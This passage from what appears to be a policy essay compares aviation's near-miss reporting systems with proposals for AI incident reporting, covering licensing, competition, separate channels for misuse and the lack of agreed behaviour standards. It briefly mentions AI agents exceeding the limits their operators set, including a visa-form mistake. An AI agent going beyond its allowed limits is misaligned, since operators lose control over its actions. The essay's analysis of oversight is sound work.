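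**No licensed profession.** Pilots may save their licences by reporting to NASA's ASRS, but AI engineers don't have licences. AI companies also lack unions like those that help run the FAA's programmes for airline staff. Both differences make the incentives of ASRS harder to copy, but people can report without them. Firefighters report near misses even though no federal regulator waives anything in return. General practices in England report very little, even though doctors have licences. An AI engineer who reports risks losing a job, so protection from the employer matters more than protection from the state. Pilots and firefighters also have a motive that AI engineers lack, since the next accident might kill them.

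**Competition.** Airlines rarely advertise that they are safer than a rival, but AI developers compete over safety and technical methods, and they have been reluctant to share details of their models and training data. Organisational lessons are the easiest to share, because a company gives away no secrets by telling others to check that a test is really offline. Lessons about training are harder to share, and developers will probably withhold most of them unless a law or an investigator requires disclosure. Wei and Heim also raise the opposite worry. The FAA works very closely with the industry it regulates, and similar closeness in AI could let a few powerful companies capture their regulator.

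ASRS deals mainly with honest mistakes, and police and security agencies handle hijackers and saboteurs. Many AI incidents involve a person who wants the model to do harm, and publishing how they managed it could help others do the same. Separate channels for accidents and misuse would solve much of this problem, but the person reporting may not know which kind of incident it is. Hugging Face, for example, did not know. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center is a useful precedent because it takes reports of everything from chemical spills to railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea, and passes each one to the right agency. Without a single entry point, AI incident reporting could become as fragmented as American cybersecurity reporting, where 22 federal agencies have at least 45 requirements, some of which duplicate others.

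**No agreed standard of correct behaviour.** An aircraft has an assigned altitude, and radar shows whether the aircraft has left it. People disagree about what a chatbot should say to a lonely teenager who talks to it for hours, and Wei and Heim note that the field has no agreed categories of incident or methods of investigation. This lack of agreement is the most serious difference from aviation for harms to people's mental health, fair treatment or political views. It matters less for AI agents, because their operators set limits and investigators can usually check whether an agent exceeded them, and the visa forms were a mistake by any standard.

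Aviation did not start with complete standards either. The FAA clarified its rules on approach clearances only after Flight 514 crashed. The NHS is still revising its categories, and its trusts and primary care providers used the latest version for only 18.3 percent of the incidents they recorded in early 2026. Macrae advises keeping categories simple and leaving investigators to explain causes. An AI authority could do this from its first year.
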